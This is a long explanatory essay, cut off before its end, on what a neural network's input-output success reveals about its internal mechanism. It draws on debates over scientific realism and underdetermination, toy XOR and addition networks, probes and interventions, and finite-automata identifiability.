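# What input-output success shows about a neural network's internal mechanism, and how to test the inference

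## The inference from behaviour to mechanism, and the debate over scientific realism

The inference from behaviour to mechanism goes from what a neural network does to how it does it. Engineers train neural networks on examples, so nobody writes down in advance how a finished network will do its task. Without special tools, people can observe only the network's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for the inputs they try. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the internal processes behind those outputs. Philosophers of science have long argued over a closely related inference, from the success of a scientific theory to its truth. Arguments on both sides of this dispute, called the debate over scientific realism, also apply to neural networks with some changes.

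### Networks and mechanisms

A neural network takes in numbers and gives out numbers. The inputs might stand for the brightness of the pixels in a photograph, and the output for the label "cat". The network computes its output using units, which are usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products (often with a constant), and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Training sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones on many examples and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

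A network small enough to check by hand makes this concrete. Suppose the task is to output 1 when two inputs, *a* and *b*, differ and 0 when they match, where each input is either 0 or 1. Here is a network with two middle units that does it:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,a-b),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,b-a),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

And here is another:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,a+b),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,a+b-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2$$

Both networks give the correct output for all four possible inputs, but they compute it differently. The upper one (the comparing network) compares *a* with *b*, while the lower one (the counting network) counts how many inputs are on and cancels the count if it reaches two.

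The two networks behave the same way on the task but have different mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use a definition of mechanism from the philosophy of science, a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce or maintain some phenomenon. A network's mechanism is therefore its internal parts, what each does, and how they combine to turn inputs into outputs. An *account* is a proposed description of that mechanism. "It compares the inputs" is a correct account of only one of the two networks.

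### Two inferences from success

People who reason from behaviour to mechanism often make two different inferences at once.

The inference from task success is that a network that does a task uses the method we would use. For example, one might infer that a network that adds long numbers correctly carries digits, as children learn to do at school. Williams and colleagues describe the standard reason for doubt, which also motivates much of mechanistic interpretability: many algorithms can do any given task, so success does not show which one the network uses. Most people would probably say that they tell whether two digits differ by comparing them, but the counting network does not compare them.

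In the inference from predictive success, investigators propose a description of a network's mechanism, use it to predict the network's outputs, find the predictions correct, and conclude that the description is true of the mechanism. The network need not perform well, because a description can succeed by correctly predicting the network's errors.

When a network makes no mistakes on a task, every account that describes a correct method predicts its outputs perfectly, because the method and the network both give the right answers. The account "it does the task our way" is one of these, which makes it easy to confuse predicting the network's outputs with identifying its mechanism. A perfect score cannot distinguish among these accounts. An investigator can therefore learn more from a network's errors than from its correct answers, since different methods tend to go wrong in different places.

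Predicting a network's outputs also differs from describing its mechanism. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers contrast mechanistic models with merely descriptive ones, which do not aim to capture a system's causal structure. "The output is 1 exactly when the inputs differ" is a perfect descriptive model of both small networks, but it does not explain how either one computes that output.

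Behaviour can still be evidence about mechanism. Williams and colleagues object to the habit of opposing "behavioural" to "mechanistic" work. They recommend studying edge cases, patterns of breakdown and other behavioural signatures of particular algorithms, instead of only scoring a network on its task. In the toy case, the four ordinary inputs could not distinguish the two mechanisms, but an input outside the task does. When *a* and *b* are both one half, the comparing network outputs 0 and the counting network outputs 1.

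### The no-miracles argument

The inference from predictive success has the same form as the one scientific realists defend. Putnam (1975), in *What Is Mathematical Truth?*, takes his definition of realism from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A realist about a theory holds that its sentences are true or false, and that something external makes them so. Scientific realists usually add that the successful theories of mature sciences are probably at least roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can observe directly.

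The best-known argument for that claim is Hilary Putnam's. He wrote in a 1975 book that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", a line that Bastianelli's *Putnam's no Miracles Argument* counts among his most quoted. In *What Is "Realism"?* (1975), Putnam argues that physicists calculate with electrons and curved space-time, and biologists with DNA molecules, and their calculations correctly predict what observers see. If those things exist, a natural explanation is that the theories are partly true accounts of how they behave. Otherwise, the correct predictions have no explanation. Putnam makes a similar point about how theories replace one another, since Newton's laws of gravitation can be derived from Einstein's theory as a limiting case. That makes sense if both men were describing the same gravitational field, Einstein more accurately, but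 it is hard to make sense of if no such field exists.

The philosopher Larry Laudan, who rejected the argument, set out its steps more carefully than its friends had. In Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) it runs as follows:

1. If scientific theories are approximately true, they will typically be successful.
2. If the central terms of scientific theories refer to real things, the theories will generally be successful.
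3. Scientific theories are successful.
4. So, probably, they are approximately true and their terms refer to real things.

The realist argument assumes that true theories tend to succeed, and infers from a theory's success that it is true. Realists offer this as an inference to the best explanation, not as a valid deduction, so its strength depends on how much better the explanation is than its competitors. The argument also needs a definition of "success", which Laudan found that realists seldom gave. He settled on a practical notion, on which a successful theory makes substantially correct predictions, leads to effective interventions in nature, and passes a battery of standard tests.

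Applied to a network, the argument is that if an account of the mechanism correctly predicts ten thousand outputs, its success would be a remarkable coincidence if the account were far from the truth. Whether it would be a coincidence depends on how many other accounts would have predicted the same outputs.

### Underdetermination

That question is one of underdetermination, where the evidence fits two or more incompatible accounts equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but the shopper could have bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

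In science the idea goes back mainly to Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science active around 1900. He started from the claim that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. *Physical Theory and Experiment* discusses the theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Physicists had derived from this theory, together with assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the reverse. Most physicists concluded that the projectile theory was false. Duhem replied that the measurement showed that the theory and the assumptions could not all be true, but not which of them was false, and that physicists who cared to try could no doubt have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result.

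Duhem gave a real example of a hypothesis being saved from apparent refutation. Otto Wiener ran an experiment that seemed to refute Franz Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Henri Poincaré then showed that physicists could keep Neumann's claim by giving up a different assumption, about which kind of energy measures the intensity of light.

Duhem confined his argument to physics. In 1951, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge, which he compared to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience contradicts our beliefs, we have wide latitude over which ones to revise. In Quine's example, someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but then sees none, can give up that belief, or their belief about what brick looks like, or their belief about which street they are on.

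The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two kinds of underdetermination that Duhem and Quine tended to mix. In "holist" underdetermination, a prediction fails and the evidence does not determine which assumption to drop. "Contrastive" underdetermination arises when predictions succeed, because the evidence that supports one theory may support a different theory just as well. Both kinds come in weaker and stronger forms. The comparing and counting networks are a weak contrastive case, since a single extra input is enough to tell them apart.

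### The pessimistic meta-induction

Underdetermination concerns rival theories that might exist, whereas the pessimistic meta-induction appeals to theories that scientists once held. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, scientists have abandoned many successful theories as false, so the success of today's theories does not justify confidence in their truth.

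Laudan's 1981 paper is the usual source for this argument, though Putnam had already raised the worry. He wrote that if every generation of scientists found that the previous generation's entities did not exist, the conclusion that ours do not exist either would become overwhelmingly compelling. He hoped to block that conclusion by reading old theories charitably. Nothing fits Niels Bohr's early description of the electron exactly, but something fits it roughly, so on this reading Bohr was talking about real electrons and got some details wrong. Putnam admitted that no reasonable amount of charity would rescue phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released.

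Laudan's criticism focused on those limits. His main example is a family of invisible fluids, including the optical aether, that physicists and chemists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries used in their explanations. The optical aether was the medium whose vibrations were supposed to be light. Theories built on it explained reflection, refraction and polarisation. Siméon Denis Poisson objected that one of them, Augustin Fresnel's wave theory, implied that a bright spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a circular disc, but experimenters looked for the spot and found it. Caloric, a fluid of heat, explained how heat conducts and radiates and its role in chemical reactions. According to current science, neither fluid exists. Laudan lists a dozen such theories, among them phlogiston chemistry and the theory that four bodily humours govern health, and adds that he could extend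 the list at will.

The items are not equally strong evidence. It would be hard to find a prediction of humoral medicine as impressive as the bright spot, and a realist can fairly ask for a stricter standard of success. But Fresnel's theory meets even a very strict standard. Laudan also found theories that were unsuccessful even though they were about something real. The theory that continents move, for example, was strikingly unsuccessful for some thirty years. So a poor record of prediction doesn't reliably show that a theory is false either.

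### How a network differs from nature

Nobody could open up light and look for the aether, but a network's owner can read every weight, record every activation for every input, rerun the same input as often as needed, and overwrite any internal value. Changing an internal value and observing the effect on the output is called an *intervention*. When both inputs are 1, forcing the second middle unit of each little network to zero leaves the comparing network's output at 0 but changes the counting network's output to 2. An investigator who had only the four ordinary inputs could therefore tell the two mechanisms apart by intervening.

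Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must guess the seat of an illness from symptoms in the whole body, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who takes the watch apart and examines each wheel. Someone who studies a network can examine its insides as the watchmaker does, but the working parts are hard to recognise. The mechanisms in the formulas above are easy to see because there are only two middle units and the task is obvious. A large network has billions of weights, and listing them all describes the network completely without explaining how it works. Williams and colleagues report that the obvious parts of networks, such as single units and single weights, often do not match any clear role. Many researchers now suspect that networks encode meaningful properties of the input across many units. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for recovering such properties, re-expresses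 a network's activations in terms of a new set of candidate parts. The number of parts it finds depends on the settings experimenters choose, and they lack a principled way to choose among the results.

Williams and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, just as a biologist can correctly describe a neuron by its firing or by the ion channels that make it fire. Two accounts that divide the same network differently may therefore both be right, and they count as rivals in an argument from underdetermination only if they contradict each other.

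The likely errors also differ. The theories Laudan cited failed because the aether and caloric did not exist. A network's units certainly exist, so an account of them more often goes wrong by crediting a part with a job it does not do. Duhem's problem remains even though researchers can intervene freely on a network, because each experiment tests the account together with assumptions about the intervention's effects. Suppose a unit is essential according to an account, but setting it to zero leaves the output unchanged. The account may be wrong, or another unit may have compensated for the loss, or setting the unit to zero may not have removed its contribution.

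Unlike physicists, though, researchers who study networks can test the inference against known answers. They can build a network around a chosen mechanism, or train one to follow a secret rule, and ask other people to work out what is inside. Once those people have committed to an account, the experimenters reveal the answer. The proportion of predictively successful accounts that prove wrong would give an error rate for the inference from predictive success. Putnam and Laudan had to argue from history, where past theories can be judged only by later ones that are themselves open to doubt.

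Someone making or judging an account of a network's mechanism can start by stating the claim definitely enough that some result could count against it. The next step is to look for other mechanisms that would produce the same behaviour, because success that two mechanisms would share is not evidence for one over the other. Only then can they judge how much the observed success should raise confidence in the claim, and compare it with earlier claims that fitted their evidence but later needed revision. They can then intervene on the network's internals at the points where the remaining mechanisms differ. Finally, they can test the whole procedure on networks whose mechanism the experimenters built in, then on networks with a planted rule that the experimenters reveal afterwards, and design a study large enough to measure how often the inference leads to a wrong conclusion.

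## Stating the claim so that it can be wrong

"It adds by carrying" combines several claims about a network, and they need different evidence. Take a network that receives two numbers from 00 to 99 and outputs their sum. After watching it answer correctly, someone might make any of four claims, each of which includes everything above it in the list and adds something more:

1. The addition claim: for every pair of numbers from 00 to 99, typed in a stated format, the network outputs the correct sum.
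2. The carry claim: it does so by way of a carry, an internal value that is 1 when the two ones digits total ten or more and 0 otherwise, and that the network uses to work out the tens digit.
3. The location claim: the carry sits in stated components, for instance two named units in the second layer.
4. The minimality claim: no smaller set of components would do.

### What bears on each claim

The addition claim is about behaviour alone, so an investigator can settle it by running all 10,000 problems. One wrong sum refutes it, unless the claimant allowed for a certain number of errors beforehand. Testing only a small sample is riskier, because a network that never carried from the ones column would still be right on the 5,500 problems whose ones digits total less than ten. Exhaustive checking quickly becomes impractical as the numbers get longer. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs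 in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) puts the number of distinct five-digit problems at 10 billion. Whether or not every problem can be checked, the claimant must state the range, because otherwise they can dismiss every failure as outside what they meant.

The same paper gives an example of a carry claim. It describes an adding transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) in terms of subtasks modelled on how people add. One subtask sums a pair of digits, another brings in the carry from the previous column, and a third also passes a carry on to the next column. The training errors, plotted digit by digit, show that the network learns each digit of the answer independently. That fits the subtasks, but also other methods that work one digit at a time.

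To test the carry claim, investigators have to look inside. They often start with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read some quantity from a network's activations. For the carry this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the carry depends only on the two ones digits. Call them *u* and *v*:

$$c = 1 \ \text{ if } \ u+v > 9.5, \qquad c = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

If one weighted sum of a layer's activations gives the digit *u* and another gives the digit *v*, then a third gives *u* + *v*, and the probe only has to check whether that sum exceeds 9.5. The probe will therefore predict the carry perfectly from a layer that encodes only the digits, whether or not the network computes the carry.

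In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say that published work often reports evidence of association in causal language. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of causal question: what goes together with what, what happens if someone intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Their example is a language model that refuses some requests. If a probe can read the refusal from a layer, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the layer causes the refusal.

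An intervention tests the carry claim more directly. In 47 + 38 = 85, the carry is 1. If an experimenter forces it to 0, the output should become 75, with the tens digit one lower and the ones digit unchanged. Any other output counts against the claim or, as Duhem would have argued, against some assumption about what the intervention did.

Even a successful intervention can be ambiguous. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, includes a model of two-digit addition that uses a carry. *MIB* looked for that carry by copying a network's internal values between problems with a carry and problems without one. It found a place that seemed to hold the carry, but concluded that the place probably held the tens digit of the answer, which changed exactly when the carry did in the test problems. Better-chosen problems would distinguish the two. For example, 15 + 26 = 41 has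 a carry of 1 and a tens digit of 4. Copying the value from that problem into 42 + 31 = 73, which has no carry, should change the output to 83 if the value is the carry and to 43 if it is the tens digit of the answer.

Evidence against the location claim need not refute the carry claim. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) studies the circuits that language models use for single digits of a sum, where a circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a given behaviour. The researchers altered the ones-digit circuit so that the new ones digit should have come with a carry. In their illustration, an output of 582 would mean that the circuit had passed the carry on, and 572 that it had changed only its own digit. Over 200 samples, outputs of the 572 type gained the most probability. So the ones-digit circuit does not seem to handle the carry, but other components may. *How Post-Training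 Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly limited conclusion. The researchers intervened on a set of directions in a model's activations that they had fitted to the carry. The results did not support a simple carry account, but the researchers caution that this does not show that the network lacks carry information.

Minimality is the hardest of the four to test. Suppose an account names ten components. Disabling them one at a time and finding that the sums go wrong each time doesn't show that all ten are needed, because two of them might cancel each other out. If one adds 5 to some internal total and the other subtracts it, disabling either would break the network, but disabling both would do no harm. A complete test covers all 1,022 smaller combinations of the ten, and each further component roughly doubles that number. The claimant should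 also specify whether "no smaller set" means no subset of these ten or, far more strongly, no set of nine anywhere in the network.

All four claims need to name the network, because "transformers carry" is too vague to be right or wrong. Large pretrained language models often seem to add without a systematic carry. But *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer, built an explicit carry at those spaces. The paper treats these findings as compatible because nothing in the large models' training data forced a systematic carry.

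Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a properly falsifiable claim about a network's internals needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects when someone intervenes on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. They think many current claims fall short, because intervening on a proposed unit often changes several behaviours at once, or works on one input but not on a similar one.

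### Solving a problem and following a rule

The addition claim gives so little support to the carry claim for a general reason, which *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) explains using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level covers the processes and representations the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers how something physical realises them. For example, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it.

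Griffiths and colleagues point out that when people reason in line with logic, logic may correctly describe the problem they are solving even if their minds don't apply rules of inference to symbols. Something more like a neural network could be solving it, approximating the logical answer very closely. Their evidence is that neural networks now do much of what researchers once took as a sign of symbols in the mind, such as combining familiar parts in new ways. For example, about 67% of the sentences generated by the early language model GPT-2 had a syntactic structure not found in its training data.

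This argument is chiefly about human minds, and it does not show that networks lack symbolic rules. Griffiths and colleagues leave open that some networks may implement a symbolic system, though they expect the truth to lie between that and having nothing symbolic inside. They also think the computational level explains something real. The adder outputs 85 for 47 + 38 partly because its training examples came from arithmetic, which is also why its behaviour looks like arithmetic, whatever its method.

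Griffiths and colleagues want researchers to compare error patterns and response times as well as accuracy. A perfect adder makes no errors to compare within its range, so an investigator has to test inputs outside that range or examine the network's internals.

### Five principles for inferring a mechanism

Examining a network's internals introduces new ways to make mistakes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose five principles for avoiding these mistakes, drawing on neuroscience, where researchers met many of the same problems earlier. They also give a warning about measurement that underlies all five principles. Researchers who copy activations from one run of a network into another can get different results depending on how they corrupt the input and score the output, so those choices are part of the evidence.

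The first principle is to treat the object named in an explanation as a hypothesis. Investigators tend to assume that the network computes at the level where their method found something. If they search single units and find one that is active exactly when the adder has to carry, they call it the carry unit. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task information from many neurons together after leaving out the neurons that individually responded to it. Investigators can run the same check on the adder by leaving out the carry unit and testing whether they can still read the carry from the other units. Sometimes the single unit will be the right object. Hu and colleagues cite image networks in which changing an interpretable unit changed the behaviour.

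Next, they separate the information a system represents from the information it uses, which the carry probe failed to distinguish. For example, researchers can use signals from much of the visual system to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

Their third distinction is between causal relevance and causal role. Suppose that disabling a component makes the adder's tens digits wrong. The component matters, but it might hold the carry, the sum of the tens digits, or something that both depend on. The errors may even originate elsewhere. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the region the singing recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream.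 In neural networks, disabling a component can also understate its contribution, because later components partly compensate for disabled attention heads (parts that move information between positions in a text). A researcher can test a proposed role by stating the operation that the component supposedly performs and working out what should change, by how much, and what should stay the same, as in the prediction of 75 for 47 + 38.

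We can know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on one another, which is the subject of the fourth principle. Experiments on mice show how to find out. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons on both sides of a region called the anterior lateral motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Apparently, each side could maintain the plan alone and restore it in the other. In the adder, silencing the two components separately and together could show whether the component for the tens digit reads the carry from the other component or computes its own copy.

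Finally, investigators should ask what stays the same across conditions and, if necessary, change what they are trying to explain. Otherwise they may mistake the details of one network for the mechanism. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that implemented it changed. If someone retrains the adder from different random weights and the carry moves to other units, the claim that the network computes a carry still holds for both networks, but the claim about which units compute it holds only for the first.

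The principles overlap, and Hu and colleagues intend investigators to revisit them rather than follow them once in order. They support the principles only with cases like these. They have not tested whether investigators who follow the principles reach fewer false conclusions.

### Whether there is one true account

So far we have written as if the adder had one true mechanism, which an account either matches or does not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend roughly that view. They hold that a network that has learned to handle new inputs already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations that lead from input to output. They call the idealised version of this explanation the ur-explanation, and think that researchers can extract it.

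This gives them a definition of fit. An account is *behaviourally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's too. If $s_i(d)$ is the activation that the account gives for layer $i$ on input $d$, and $x_i(d)$ is the network's actual activation, then a faithful account has

$$s_i(d) \approx x_i(d) \quad \text{for each layer } i \text{ and the inputs } d \text{ in the chosen data.}$$

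An account of how the network computes 47 + 38 must correctly describe what each layer holds, as well as give the final answer of 85.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for calling a pattern of activations a representation. For the carry, these are that the pattern correlates with the carry, that removing that information makes the network perform worse, and that someone can make the network misrepresent the carry, for example by copying in a pattern that leads it to treat 42 + 31 as a sum with a carry. Someone who accepts these conditions has said fairly precisely what would refute the carry claim.

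Their case for believing in ur-explanations uses the no-miracles argument twice. First, a network's success on new inputs would be miraculous if nothing inside it corresponded to the structure of its task. Second, if a researcher's account predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass the tests for representations, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the account were far from the ur-explanation. The second step is more convincing because it requires much more of an account than correct outputs. But the argument does not establish their further conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique, since two accounts might both approximately predict the activations and still interpret them differently.

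The definition also leaves the investigator to decide which pattern of activations corresponds to "carry = 1" and how close a match is close enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, saying that the best explanation depends on the concepts people bring to it and what they want to do with it.

Pragmatists judge an account of a network by how well it serves its purposes. Williams and colleagues, who doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a network, would judge each way by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats accounts as statistical estimates, similarly holds that an account is a useful model for predicting, manipulating and controlling a system, and that no single account is the correct one. Which account does best is still objective once researchers have fixed which questions an account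 should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Researchers could pick the questions to suit a favourite account, and the paper's only safeguard is that they must report what they picked.

The paper's conciliatory reply to realists is that anyone who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Realists, too, therefore have to ask about identifiability, the property that only one account fits the available evidence, however much of it anyone collects. Preferring simpler accounts helps, but sometimes two equally simple ones remain. The pragmatists seem right on this point, since someone who believes that the adder has a single true mechanism may still have no way to tell which of two accounts describes it.

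### What "misleading" means on each view

Suppose that the adder estimates the sum, works out the last digit exactly, and outputs the number nearest its estimate that ends in that digit, without ever carrying. For 47 + 38, it might estimate 83, find that the answer ends in 5, and output 85. Someone who does not know this proposes the carry account, which correctly predicts all 10,000 outputs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the account misleading because it describes a step that the network never performs. The account's perfect predictions make it only behaviourally faithful.

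A pragmatist would judge the carry account by what it is used for. It works well for predicting sums in the stated range. It fails a teacher who wants the network to imitate a pupil who forgets to carry, because following it would mean switching off a value that does not exist. It also fails an engineer who wants to know what will happen if noise disturbs the network. Noise that flipped a carry would make sums that needed one come out ten too low and the rest ten too high, whereas noise that disturbs a size estimate can make any sum too high or too low.

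The two views differ most when no test separates competing accounts of a mechanism. Suppose an adder does carry, and there are two accounts of how. In one, the component for the tens digit reads the carry from elsewhere in the network, and in the other it computes the carry itself. If none of the researchers' chosen questions can distinguish the accounts, a pragmatist reports both and regards neither as misleading for answering those questions. A realist holds that at least one is false, even if nobody can say which.

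Anyone measuring how often people infer the wrong mechanism from input-output success therefore has to choose a standard of error before seeing the answer. By the realist standard, the claim that the estimating adder works by carrying is an error whatever anyone uses it for. By the pragmatist standard, it is an error for the teacher and the engineer but not for someone who only wants to predict sums, so the investigators must also record what the claim will be used for.

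## Finding rival mechanisms with the same behaviour

The estimating adder was a rival to the carry account because it produced the same 10,000 sums without carrying. In practice, an investigator has to search for such rivals, and how hard they are to rule out depends on how many inputs they agree on. This underdetermination has two grades. In grade one, two mechanisms agree on every input tested so far but would differ on some other input. In grade two, they agree on every possible input, so behavioural tests alone cannot separate them.

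### Agreement on the inputs tested

The counting and comparing networks, whose task is exclusive-or, are a grade-one case. The counting network outputs ReLU(*a* + *b*) − 2·ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), and the comparing network outputs ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*), where ReLU(*z*) is max(0, *z*). The table shows the values of their middle units on the task's four inputs and on one input outside it.

| Input (*a*, *b*) | Counting: ReLU(*a*+*b*) | Counting: ReLU(*a*+*b*−1) | Counting: output | Comparing: ReLU(*a*−*b*) | Comparing: ReLU(*b*−*a*) | Comparing: output |
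|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | **0** | 2 | 0 | **2** |

At (2, 0), the counting network counts to two and cancels the count, while the comparing network outputs the size of the difference between the inputs, which is 2. Neither output is wrong, because exclusive-or is not defined for an input of 2.

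The comparing network always outputs the absolute difference between *a* and *b*. For inputs of zero or more, the counting network outputs *a* + *b* when the sum is at most 1, and 2 − (*a* + *b*) when it is larger. Within the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, these formulas agree along all four edges and nowhere inside. An investigator could therefore hold one input at 0 or 1, try a thousand values from 0 to 1 for the other, and find that the networks agree every time. A single test with both inputs strictly between 0 and 1 would be more useful than those thousand, because the networks' outputs differ there.

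Two rival networks can be combined to make infinitely many. For any number *t*, a network with four middle units can output *t* times the counting network's answer plus (1 − *t*) times the comparing network's answer. This network gets all four task inputs right, and its output at (2, 0) is 2(1 − *t*), which can be any number. The four correct answers therefore do not limit the output at (2, 0) unless the investigator also knows something about the network's size or training.

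An investigator can find candidates for a real network by building a network that uses a different method for the task, retraining the original from other random weights, or altering it in ways that leave the tested outputs unchanged. The investigator then looks for an input on which the candidates give different outputs. Asking a language model for an explanation is quicker, but *Position*, a paper accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that language models tend to reduce many explanations that fit the data to a single fluent story. Anyone using one should therefore ask it for several explanations that contradict each other.

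### Equally accurate models that diverge in use

Engineers encountered grade one as a practical problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source as the training data, kept back for testing). Nothing in such a procedure favours one of these models over another, so arbitrary details determine which one it returns.

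Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. The model divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate *β* and stay infectious for *D* days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people *I* changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\left(\beta-\frac{1}{D}\right)I$$

Early case counts therefore determine only *β* − 1/*D*. Suppose this is 0.25 per day. A one-day disease with *β* = 1.25 and a twenty-day disease with *β* = 0.3 both fit the counts. But in the model, about 2% of the population is infected at the peak of the one-day disease, compared with about 53% for the twenty-day disease. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so its equations were exactly right, but the peaks they forecast still differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of *D* from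 which they started the fitting.

They found a similar pattern in real medical data. They built 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Clusters of variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one variant from a cluster, and different models used different ones. All the models did about equally well on held-out data from the mainly British group that supplied the training data. Their performance varied far more on people whom the study classed as non-British, and how well a model did on the first group barely predicted how well it did on the second (the rank correlation was 0.135).

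D'Amour and colleagues retrained each deep network several times with small changes to the training procedure, such as a new random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training like the starting weights. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their seed all scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test images. In every application they examined, from image recognition to health records, models with similar ordinary accuracy performed differently on tests aimed at particular weaknesses.

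Equal accuracy is a looser kind of agreement than grade one. Two classifiers that each score 75.9% could disagree on as many as 48.2% of the test images, if they never made a mistake on the same image. Comparing their answers image by image might therefore reveal a difference in mechanism before anyone designs a special test. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) extends this concern to claims that one model beats another. It points out that copies of one medical-imaging model can differ significantly because of the seed alone, and uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence such claims then need.

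Models that behave differently on some input must differ inside, so these results show that training produces rival mechanisms in practice. They show less about how fundamentally those mechanisms differ. The eye-pressure models, for instance, all add up weighted variants and differ only in which variants they use.

### What experiments on a sealed machine can determine

More testing may not solve this problem. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what someone can learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to another state or leaves it in the same one, and each state displays an output. According to *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996), the main conclusion of the work that followed is that experimenters cannot in general determine which state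 the machine started in.

A machine with one lamp and two buttons shows why. It starts in state P, Q or R, with the lamp off in each. The red button switches the lamp on for good from P or Q, and does nothing from R. The blue button switches it on for good from Q or R, and does nothing from P. If someone presses red and the lamp comes on, the machine must have started in P or Q, but no later press can reveal which, because the machine ends up in the same state either way. Someone with two copies in the same starting state could identify that state by pressing red on one and blue on the other. The owner of a neural network can do the same by rerunning the network from the same starting point as often as they like.

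No finite series of tests rules out a larger machine that counts its inputs and changes its behaviour once the tests are over. An experimenter can rule this out if they know the machine has at most *N* states and can restart it. Trying every sequence of up to 2*N* − 1 inputs then determines how it will respond to any longer sequence, because any two machines of that size that behave differently will do so within 2*N* − 1 inputs. For a machine with two buttons and at most ten states, this takes 524,288 sequences of 19 presses.

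Even then, the experimenter knows only the behaviour. Calude and colleagues distinguish two kinds of simulation. Machine A *simulates* machine B if every state of B has a partner state in A that produces the same outputs whatever inputs follow. A *strongly simulates* B if the transitions also match, so that an input that takes B from state *s* to state *s′* takes A from the partner of *s* to the partner of *s′*. Calude and colleagues give a pair of ten-state machines that simulate each other, although neither strongly simulates the other.

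For a simpler pair, suppose a lamp lights on every sixth press of a button. Each press could advance the mechanism one step around a ring of 12 states, with two evenly spaced states that light the lamp, or a ring of 18 states, with three. After 12 presses, the smaller ring is back at its starting state and the larger one is not, so no matching of their states can stay in step. An observer who sees only the lamp could not tell which ring is inside, however many times they pressed the button.

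Calude and colleagues also prove that among all the machines with a given behaviour, there is only one smallest machine, apart from the names of its states. Merging every pair of states that no sequence of inputs can distinguish produces this machine, which has six states for the lamp. Complete knowledge of behaviour thus identifies the smallest machine that could be in the box, but the actual machine may be larger.

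### Agreement on every input

Neural networks have their own grade-two cases. The larger of two numbers can be written in two ways:

$$\max(a,b)\;=\;a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)\;=\;b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$$

Each formula gives a network with one middle unit and a direct connection that carries *a* or *b* to the output. Given 3 and 5, the network that starts from *a* adds its middle unit's value, 2, to 3, while the network that starts from *b* adds 0 to 5. Both output 5, and their outputs also match for every other pair of numbers.

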